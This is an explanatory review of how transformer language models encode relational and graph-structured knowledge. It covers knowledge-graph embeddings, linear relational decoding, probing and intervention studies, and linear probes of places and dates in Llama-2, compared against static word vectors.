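# How language models internally represent relational and graph-structured knowledge

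## Relations, graphs and what it means for a model to represent them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. During training it learns many facts, most of which link one thing to another, such as that Rome is the capital of Italy or that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Some models also learn the fixed structure of a game board or a city's streets. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights to improve the model's predictions. Because nobody programs this knowledge in, researchers have to work out afterwards how the weights represent a link such as the one between Rome and Italy.

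### Triples and knowledge graphs

The standard notation for a fact of this kind is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Rome, capital of, Italy). The order matters, since Italy is not the capital of Rome. Longer statements can be split into several triples. For example, *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) splits a sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy into triples including (Leonard Nimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, character in, Star Trek).

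A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, with each entity as a node and each relation as a labelled arrow from subject to object. Spock is the object of one triple above and the subject of the other, so a path runs from Nimoy through Spock to Star Trek. A multi-hop question is one that requires following such a path to answer.

These graphs can be very large. In 2015, Nickel and colleagues put Google's at 570 million entities and 18 billion facts, and Freebase, a public database that volunteers helped to fill, at 40 million entities and 637 million facts. They are also incomplete, and Freebase had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Much of the work on turning relations into vectors came out of attempts to predict the missing triples.

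### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The layer adds the output of both blocks to the vector that was already there. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, write the step for GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, as

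xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

where i is the token's position, l the layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The vector xᵢˡ is the hidden state of token i after layer l. At the top of the stack an output head converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest score gives the model's top prediction for the next token.

A name such as "The Space Needle" covers several tokens, and the model has received the whole name only at the last one. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at that token as the subject's vector. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the early layers as adding information to this vector, so that about halfway through the model's layers the vector for "Miles Davis" already holds what the model needs to name his instrument.

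### Putting a relation into vectors

The idea that a network could learn useful vectors for people from facts about their family ties alone goes back to *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986). Hinton used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each, and described them with twelve relations such as father, aunt and nephew. Each person had their own input unit, so the input encoded no similarity between people. The network compressed this input into a layer of six units before combining it with the relation.

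Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 possible questions of the form "who is Colin's aunt?". Afterwards, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Hinton had supplied none of these categories, which emerged because they made the family facts easier to express. The network answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run and three in another. That is thin evidence of generalization, and the categories are the more impressive result.

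Hinton's network needed further layers to combine a person with a relation. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, used a single matrix multiplication instead. Each entity gets a vector and each relation a matrix W, and the predicted object is the entity nearest to W times the subject's vector. Their first example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9. If the digits are spaced evenly around a circle, "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252). After seeing 70 of the 90 facts, the method learned an equivalent arrangement and completed all 90.

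Linear relational embedding (LRE), using three-dimensional vectors, answered correctly on the family trees when Paccanaro and Hinton held out twelve triples, while the 1986 network typically made an error or two with only four held out. Training has to push wrong answers away as well as pull the right one closer, because otherwise shrinking every vector to zero would be a perfect solution. Later researchers added an offset, giving object ≈ W × subject + b, and Hernandez and colleagues estimate this form of LRE from language models.

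In *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), Bordes, Usunier and colleagues dropped the matrix and kept only the offset, so that object ≈ subject + b. They were motivated by hierarchies. If a family tree is drawn with each generation on its own row, the step from parent to child is always the same distance down the page. On an extract of Freebase with 1,345 relations, their method, TransE, used 0.81 million parameters, while a bilinear method called RESCAL used 87.8 million. TransE ranked the right entity in its top ten 47.1% of the time, compared with 44.1% for RESCAL.

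RESCAL scores a candidate pair of entities instead of computing an object. The score is sᵀMo, where s and o are the two entity vectors and M is a matrix for the relation. This multiplies each coordinate of s by each coordinate of o, weights each product by one entry of M, and adds the results. In an example from Nickel and colleagues, one coordinate stands for "good actor" and another for "prestigious award", and a large entry linking the two raises the score for Alec Guinness receiving an Academy Award. The score is called "bilinear" because it is linear in s for a fixed o, and linear in o for a fixed s.

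### A worked example

Four places in two dimensions are enough to compare the schemes. Put cities on the horizontal axis and countries on the vertical one:

- Rome = (1, 0) and Paris = (−1, 0)
- Italy = (0, 1) and France = (0, −1)

For "capital of", the linear scheme needs a matrix that moves the first coordinate into the second place. The matrix W with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) does this. W × Rome = (0, 1), which is Italy, and W × Paris = (0, −1), which is France.

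Translation fails on these vectors. The offset from Rome to Italy is (−1, 1) and the offset from Paris to France is (1, −1), so no single b works for both. If Italy were at (1, 1) and France at (−1, 1), b = (0, 1) would work for both capitals. Each scheme therefore requires the entity vectors to be arranged in a certain way relative to one another, which makes it possible to test for the scheme inside a trained model.

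For the bilinear scheme, go back to the original vectors and let M have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Multiplying Rome into M gives (0, 1). The score is then 1 with Italy, −1 with France and 0 with either city. (This M is just W transposed. Any linear map yields a bilinear score in the same way, because sᵀWᵀo is the dot product of Ws with o.)

The schemes come apart once relations have to fit together.

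| Scheme | Inverse relation | Chain of two relations | Symmetric relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, o ≈ Ws | W⁻¹, where it exists | W₂W₁ | W undoes itself |
| Translation, o ≈ s + b | −b | b₁ + b₂ | b = 0 |
| Bilinear, score sᵀMo | Mᵀ | M₁M₂ | M = Mᵀ |

In the symmetric case, Italy borders France and France borders Italy, so translation requires Italy + b = France and France + b = Italy. Adding the equations gives 2b = 0, so the offset b is zero and the two countries share the same point. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, note that training therefore pushes entities with a symmetric relation towards each other. An approximate fit hardly helps, because if both equations hold to within an error ε, then b is no longer than ε and the two countries lie within 2ε of each other.

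Bordes and colleagues considered the zero offset convenient because it lets siblings be placed together. That is reasonable for siblings but much less so for neighbouring countries or married couples. A bilinear model doesn't need to place related entities together. If the matrix B, with rows (0, 0) and (0, −1), represents "borders", the model scores Italy and France at 1 in both directions without changing their positions.

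Reversing a bilinear relation takes no further learning. The score sᵀMo is a single number, so it equals its transpose, oᵀMᵀs. Mᵀ therefore scores "has as its capital" exactly as well as M scores "capital of". In the example, if o is the vector for Italy, oᵀMᵀ gives (1, 0), the vector for Rome.

Applying the matrices in turn follows a chain of relations. Rome times M is (0, 1), and that times B is (0, −1), which is France, matching the fact that Rome is the capital of a country that borders France. The product MB is therefore a matrix for the two-step relation. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (2015) motivates this with an extreme case in which every entity has its own dimension and each relation's matrix has a 1 wherever a link exists and 0 elsewhere. Multiplication then follows the edges of the graph exactly, and the non-zero entries of the result mark the entities reached.

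The chain rule may fail when there are fewer dimensions than entities. Summing over every possible middle entity e gives sᵀM₁(Σeeᵀ)M₂o. This matches the plain product sᵀM₁M₂o, up to scale, only if the entity vectors are spread evenly enough that Σeeᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The vectors for the four places above happen to meet this condition.

Translation can also chain relations by adding offsets, but addition ignores order, so it assigns the same offset to "the father of one's wife" and "the wife of one's father", which are different relations. Matrix products generally depend on order. These properties don't establish what a transformer does, which has to be tested empirically. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) report bilinear structure in some small transformers.

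### Decoding, geometry and use

Hinton and the designers of the later schemes chose how their systems would combine entities with relations, but nobody chooses how a language model does this for facts. The claim that a model "represents" a relation therefore needs evidence, and people use the word in at least three ways. They may mean that the relation can be decoded, so that some function recovers it from the hidden states. They may mean that it has a simple geometry, such as a single offset or matrix that works for every pair of entities in the relation. Or they may mean that the model uses the relation to produce its output.

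Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. A complicated function might extract a capital's country from vectors with no simple arrangement, and a simple arrangement might be in a part of the hidden state that later layers don't use. Information that a model never uses is a poor guide to its behavior, which matters to anyone trying to find out what the model represents as true. When someone edits a fact in the model, the geometry may determine whether the reversed and chained facts change too.

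The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They collect hidden states for entities with known answers, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Testing on unseen entities is essential because hidden states often have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, if there are no more examples than dimensions and the vectors are linearly independent. If a linear probe succeeds on unseen entities, that is evidence that the property is decodable and has a simple geometry. Success with a more flexible probe is evidence only of decodability, because the probe may be computing the property itself.

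Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect. For that, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change hidden states or weights and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss a clear example from 2017, a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron whose activity tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the researchers who found the neuron fixed its value at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one. Hernandez and colleagues likewise test separately whether an LRE reproduces a model's answers and whether inverting the LRE yields an edit that changes them.

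### A definition of a world model

Li and colleagues wrote their paper because people were arguing about "world models" without agreeing on the term. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room w. A camera turns it into an input α(w), and the first part of the network turns that input into an internal state f₁(α(w)). A person could also simplify the room directly, with a function φ that reduces it to the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function g reads that same floor-plan state from the internal state:

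g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Both g and φ have to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Without this restriction, almost any network would qualify. g is often required to be linear, which makes it a linear probe. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately, so a network that mixes a world model with cruder rules of thumb can still qualify.

The definition concerns the inside of the network, so perfect behaviour is not enough. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Representing the current state is sufficient; the network does not also have to be able to simulate the effects of actions.

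Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This can be hard to satisfy because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social structure. The world model counts as emergent only if no simple function could read it from the output either. For example, a network trained to report sentiment will represent sentiment internally, but that representation isn't emergent because it can be read from the output.

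The last condition is causal. The state that g reads must determine some varying aspect of the network's output. If it determines the entire output, Li and colleagues call the world model causally complete, and they doubt that anyone will find a complete one inside ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most local world models, which hold only for some range of inputs. The causal condition matters most in disputes about language models, because a representation that does not affect the output does little to explain it.

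In a transformer, the internal state has to include the hidden states of all the tokens at a given layer, because later layers can draw on any of them. A transformer may also read and write the same information at several layers, so a probe can succeed at one layer even though intervening at that layer alone has no effect. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information than a successful one is that it does.

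## How far recalling a fact can be copied by a linear map

An LRE replaces most of a language model with one matrix and one offset. Whether this approximation is reasonable depends on what the model's layers do to complete a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

### How a transformer recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied recall by disabling parts of GPT-J and a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, then measuring how much recall worsened. Each model got about 1,200 prompts that it normally completed correctly.

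In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the subject at selected layers. If the prediction got worse, important information had been passing from the subject to the last token at those layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. The last token therefore takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

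By that point the subject's hidden state has changed a great deal. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output head to this state to rank the vocabulary, then checked how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". When they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of this information after the embedding stage. It does so mainly in the early MLP blocks, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment. Switching off ten consecutive MLP blocks in GPT-2 reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

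The last step picks out one attribute. An attention block adds together the outputs of several heads that work in parallel. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was already the top-ranked token in the output of at least one attention block at the last token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the heads weren't just passing on whatever was most prominent there. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some head linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. Some of the knowledge therefore seems to be in the attention weights as well as in the enriched subject.

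Both methods are approximate. A ranking of the vocabulary is only a rough guide to what a vector contains, especially in early layers, and blocking attention at some layers doesn't remove information that passed between the tokens in earlier layers.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe three kinds of attention head. Some attend mostly to the subject and output its attributes, including ones the prompt didn't ask for. Others attend mostly to the relation and don't favour the correct attribute for the subject in the prompt. A third group attends to both. The model produces the right answer because several of these groups support it at once.

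If enrichment has already put the answer into the subject's hidden state, the remaining computation might be simple enough for a linear map to copy.

### Estimating the map

Hernandez and colleagues estimate such a map from the model's own derivatives. Fix a relation and a layer. Let s be the subject's hidden state at that layer, and let F(s) be the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the output head predicts the object. F stands for everything the model does in between, which is far from linear. Close to any one subject s₁, however, it has a linear approximation:

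F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Multiplying out gives J₁s plus a constant, F(s₁) − J₁s₁, which is the matrix-and-offset form of an LRE. This approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only near s₁, and Hernandez and colleagues wanted to find out whether it also works for other subjects.

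They compute the Jacobian and the constant for eight subjects and average them:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Each prompt begins with the other seven facts as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer in the intended way. Unlike a probe, the map is not trained, so everything in it comes from the model's own computation.

The raw map underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. For the sports that people play, the true change was about 2.5 times as large as W predicted, and for capital cities about 4.2 times. Hernandez and colleagues put this down to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the transformer and so hides changes in their size. They compensate by multiplying W by a constant β:

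LRE(s) = βWs + b

Each model has a single β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. Average faithfulness on GPT-J was 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.59 with β = 2.25. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but it still agreed with the model 17% of the time.

Running the map backwards gives an intervention. GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. Let o and o′ be the final hidden states that produce those two answers. If the map is right, the change to make in Miles Davis's hidden state is

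Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and the model should then predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. In practice the full inverse works badly. W barely responds to some directions, and inverting it means dividing by very small numbers, which amplifies noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the directions to which W responds most strongly. They count the swap as a success if the new object becomes the model's top prediction.

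### Results on 47 relations

The dataset covers more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations. Of these, 26 are factual, 8 are commonsense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 are linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb) and 7 concern biases (such as the gender associated with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and for each model kept only the facts it got right. They scored only the first token of the object.

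For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most subjects. The map's faithfulness to GPT-J was about 0.93 for superlatives of adjectives and 0.84–0.87 for capital cities, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 0.41–0.46 for people's occupations. For the CEOs of companies, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6%, even though GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly when prompted. The relations with the worst results tend to have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

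Simpler methods did worse, including adding an offset without a matrix and fitting an ordinary linear regression to the same eight examples. The LRE did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer had acted, which fits the enrichment account. Relations that were easy in one model were largely easy in the others. The rank correlation with GPT-J was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B.

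Swaps succeeded more often than predictions, 81% of the time on average for GPT-J. A swap can work even where the map alone would give a wrong answer, because the real model still does the decoding. Faithfulness and swap success were clearly linked across relations, with a correlation of 0.84, but tuning somewhat inflated that figure. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to make swaps work as well as possible, and chose β to make the two measures agree. The correlation was 0.74 when they chose the layer and rank for faithfulness instead, and 0.58 with β = 1.

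How well the map works depends heavily on the layer. For "plays the sport of", the map was faithful in GPT-J from layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness collapsed. This didn't happen when the prompt was just a list of names and sports, with each sport straight after the name. One explanation is that the later layers prepare the next word. After "Lionel Messi" that word is normally "plays", so the model may overwrite what it had gathered about Messi at that position. If the next word is the sport itself, that information stays useful. Swaps stop working at an earlier layer than predictions do, perhaps because attention in the lower layers has by then carried information about the original subject to later tokens.

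### One map for each relation?

Hernandez and colleagues estimated and tested each map separately. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when a map is applied to the subjects of a different relation. If each relation has its own map, the output should usually be nonsense.

They applied every map to the subjects of every other relation and recorded the scores in a grid, with one row for each map and one column for each set of subjects. Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they trained their maps and scored them against the true object instead of the model's own answer. On the original 47 relations, most maps scored highest on their own relation's subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's. The maps for three relations about gender (of occupations, university degrees and personal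 characteristics) were nearly interchangeable, and the occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics map did.

Most of the original relations have little in common, so Christ and colleagues built a larger set of 79 with deliberate overlaps. The grid for this set showed clear blocks. Maps that output a country worked on one another's subjects, as did maps that output an antonym. Scores between unrelated blocks were zero. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Some overlaps were less interesting. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "highest" and "high" start with the same token. Another block consisted of maps that mostly copy part of the subject, as when a theorem's name includes the mathematician's.

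Christ and colleagues also tested how much of the information in the maps is redundant. Each GPT-J matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Their compressed version shrinks the subject's vector to a few coordinates, multiplies it by a small matrix, and expands the result back to full size. The small matrix is a weighted mixture of a few matrices shared by all the relations, and each relation has a vector that sets the weights. With 50 coordinates for subjects, 50 for objects and eight shared matrices, for example, the system needs about 460,000 numbers.

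Compressed systems with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the full set of Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41 when scored against the true objects. The two aren't directly comparable, because the compressed systems were trained on correct answers and each Jacobian map came from only eight examples. The compressed maps' results were more modest on unseen subjects, averaging 0.42 across the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

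The compressed system generalized even less well to unseen relations. Given a vector for a new relation, it produced a good map only if the relation was so similar to one in the training set that their maps were practically interchangeable. The exception was arithmetic, where the system reached 0.96 on unseen relations after training on others such as "number plus 6".

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties. A map for "country of X" extracts the country from the subject's hidden state, whether X is a capital city or a dish. It doesn't need to distinguish "is the capital of" from "is a dish from", because the type of subject determines which one applies. This weakens the claim that each relation has its own map.

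That explanation fails when one subject has two answers of the same type. Australia's capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney, so a map that only extracts "city" from Australia can't be right about both. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases in OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. It combines the offset from the "capital city" LRE with the matrix term from the "largest city" LRE. This hybrid produced the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, the same number as the intact capital map, while the offset alone produced none. The reverse hybrid produced the correct largest city for 8 countries, against 12 for the intact map. Swapping the matrix terms between "plays the sport" and "plays the position" also made little difference in a test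 on 24 athletes.

In these cases, the offset determines which relation the map computes, and the matrix supplies information about the subject that is useful for more than one relation. The samples are small, and even the intact map recovered only 12 capitals, while the model itself recalled all 22. But the result fits well with what Christ and colleagues found.

The offset contributes more for some relations than for others. Xia and Kalita tested GPT-J on 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural. The matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, and adding the offset raised this to 95%. On relations outside morphology, the matrix alone reached 40%, and the offset raised this to 61%. They found a similar contrast in other languages with Llama-7b, although they did not try any swaps.

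### Where the relation enters

In a transformer, the relation comes from the prompt text around the subject, and Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last token earlier than information about the subject. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tried to read the relation at that token, using probes that predict which relation the model is about to complete rather than the object.

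Popovič and Färber gave four models sentences with blanks for the two entities and recorded activations just before the model produced the object. A probe then chose among five relations, given five examples of each. Its accuracy was highest, at 90–91%, when its input was the separate contribution of each attention head. With the combined state after attention, accuracy was 75–87%. It fell to about 65% when the input included only what the heads had drawn from the subject's last token. This is still well above the 20% expected from guessing, presumably because the subject's type rules out some relations. But most of the information about the relation comes from elsewhere in the sentence.

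With 16 relations to choose from, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was between 67% and 72%, but scores varied widely between relations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was about 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and about 40% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects and for those whose two entities tend to be connected in several ways at once. In the second case, the model may add together the vectors for the different relations, making them hard for a linear probe to separate, but Popovič and Färber could not distinguish this from other explanations. They also did not test whether the model uses the directions that their probes found.

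### Probes of newer models

Researchers can also use linear probes to look for attributes, such as a person's occupation or a building's location, in the subject's hidden state. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* for two Qwen models, two Llama models and Phi-4. The paper is mainly about how little room this kind of storage needs, and it uses the probes as a check on pretrained models.

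The output head has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a matrix and an offset to turn the subject's hidden state into the row for the first token of the true answer. They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest. Their measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. These are the averages over the five models, each at its best layer:

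| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

For people, the embeddings alone gave 0.44. Performance then rose through the middle layers, and the best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the model. This is what we would expect from enrichment.

Ravfogel and colleagues had used Claude to compile the facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia text to a public knowledge graph. They tested three of the models, using only facts that the model knew, meaning the first token of the right answer was among its top three predictions. The probe's first choice was correct for only 53–55% of these known facts. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time, so the probes clearly use information about individual subjects.

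Ravfogel and colleagues say that Hernandez and colleagues reported no linear encoding of the output head's rows, and that their own probes find one because of more data and a better training objective. They describe the rows as a harder target than the final hidden state, which Hernandez and colleagues used. The new test may not be harder in practice, since both methods end by comparing a predicted vector with all the rows of the output head and checking which token comes first. The more important difference is that Ravfogel and colleagues train their map on true answers. Its success shows that the attribute is linearly decodable, but not that the model's own route from subject to answer is close to linear, which is what the Jacobian method tests. The two results are therefore compatible. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

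### Matching arrangements in distant domains

All of these methods look for a map from a subject to its object. Two related sets of things could also be arranged in similar ways in the model's representation space, even if nobody knows the map between them. For example, "icy water" might be positioned relative to "boiling water" roughly as 1 °C is relative to 100 °C, although words for water and temperatures are in quite different parts of the space.

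Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, tested whether Gemma 2's representations of water reflect differences in temperature, using 18 words from "ice" to "steam". They represented each concept by the difference between the average hidden state in texts that express it and in texts that don't. They then took the step from a colder concept to a warmer one, such as from icy to boiling water, and measured how similar each step was to every other step. They did the same for the matching temperatures. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. When the labels were randomly reassigned, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 only 5% of the time.

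The corresponding steps themselves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. So the model has no general "warmer" direction that applies to both water and numbers, and a probe for one would have missed the connection. The same method found matching arrangements for three common metaphors: argument as war, ideas as food, and importance as size. The result for ideas and food at the main layer lost statistical significance when Cowley and colleagues removed one poorly represented pair. Professions such as medicine and law each have a practitioner, a client and a workplace, but only 2 of 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance.

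The main findings also held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. A single linear map between two domains would need their arrangements to match in some way, so the match is encouraging for linear accounts. But Cowley and colleagues did not fit such a map, or change hidden states to test whether the models use the match.

### What a good linear fit can show

High faithfulness on new subjects shows that, for the relation and layer tested, the rest of the model behaves much like one matrix and one offset. Rohweder and colleagues argue that the faithfulness score mostly reflects the subjects rather than how linear the relation is.

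On OLMo-3-7B, LRE faithfulness was 87.5% for capital cities and 7.5% for people's fathers. Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict such scores without using the relation. They averaged Jacobians as in an LRE, but with the neutral prompt "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the subject. They then checked how highly the resulting vector ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 and was lowest in GPT-J. On this view, a linear map works for capitals because a country's hidden state already makes its capital prominent, and it fails for fathers because few people are known for who their father is.

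The exceptions show that a map can score well for uninteresting reasons. The LRE for the gender of a first name was much more faithful than the neutral prompt predicted, but there were only two likely answers. The LRE for universities benefited because only the first token was scored. OLMo's predicted first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset, and a map can match that without encoding where any particular person studied.

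A good fit isn't evidence that the model knows the facts, either. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The right response was to decline to answer. The models invented answers more often for relations with a better linear fit, and the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. For example, one model placed a made-up star called Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. (Lu and colleagues trained their maps and measured the fit differently, but their measure closely tracks faithfulness.)

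Lu and colleagues suspect that the linear structure itself makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible object for a subject that doesn't exist. A matrix and an offset will turn any vector into some output, so if the vector for an invented name resembles a star's, the output may well be a constellation. They have no causal evidence for this yet. On questions about real subjects, a better linear fit was associated with more accurate answers, so the same structure may help the model answer correctly when it has the information and lead to false answers when it doesn't.

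A model can know a relation even when a linear map fits it poorly. GPT-J could name dozens of CEOs that no linear map recovered, so it must represent those facts in some way this method can't capture.

The swap test provides stronger evidence than any of these scores. If adding Δs changes the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", the later layers must respond to that direction in the hidden state. But the test checks only the relation being swapped. After the edit, the model might still give Alton, Illinois, as Miles Davis's birthplace, or it might give Cat Stevens's details for other facts about him too.

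## Places and dates read from the hidden states of language models

A question about a capital city has a limited list of possible answers, but questions about where a city is or when someone died have numerical answers with distances between them. If a model's hidden states preserved those distances, the model would contain something like a map or a timeline.

### Probes for coordinates and dates

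Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for both in the Llama-2 models. They compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through the model and recorded the hidden state at its last token after every layer. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If each row of A is one hidden state and each row of Y the matching coordinates or date, the probe is the matrix W that minimizes

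‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how much of its training data the probe can memorize.

These scores are for names the probes had not seen. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Names | Number | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
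| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes, with a layer of 256 neurons, did little or no better. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, roughly as expected from enrichment. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

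Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that such scores could mislead. Suppose the model had a separate direction for each country, which recorded only whether a place was in that country. A probe could weight each direction by the latitude of the country's centre, and would then assign that latitude to every place in the country. The latitudes would come from the probe's weights, not from the model.

To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country, then checked where the probes put those places. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. Chance is 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. When a New York borough was left out, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is near chance. It hardly changed when a century was left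 out, but a missing century usually has known centuries on both sides.

The probes tended to place a country left out of their training data in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry itself, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of membership features could still explain the result.

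Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a handful of neurons, testing each on a few examples. One neuron in the 7B model tracked release dates, and fixing its activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off another neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but left open whether the models use them for wider reasoning about the world.

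### The same probes on word vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn an enormous collection of superficial statistics or a coherent model of what lies behind the text. They took their results as evidence for a coherent model, but they did not run their probes on something that contains only the statistics, which Barenholtz (2026) did in *World Properties without World Models*.

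The comparison used static word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. These methods give each word one vector, based on the words that tend to occur near it, and use that vector in every sentence. The vector for a longer name is the average of its words' vectors. With the same names and the same split into training and test data, static vectors reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 on coordinates and 0.42–0.57 on year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark's two Llama-2 models had scored 0.88 and 0.91 for places worldwide, and 0.79 and 0.84 for historical figures.

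Some of the associations that help are easy to see. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", places further west to those of "ucla" and "purdue", and places further south to those of "mozambican" and "dengue".

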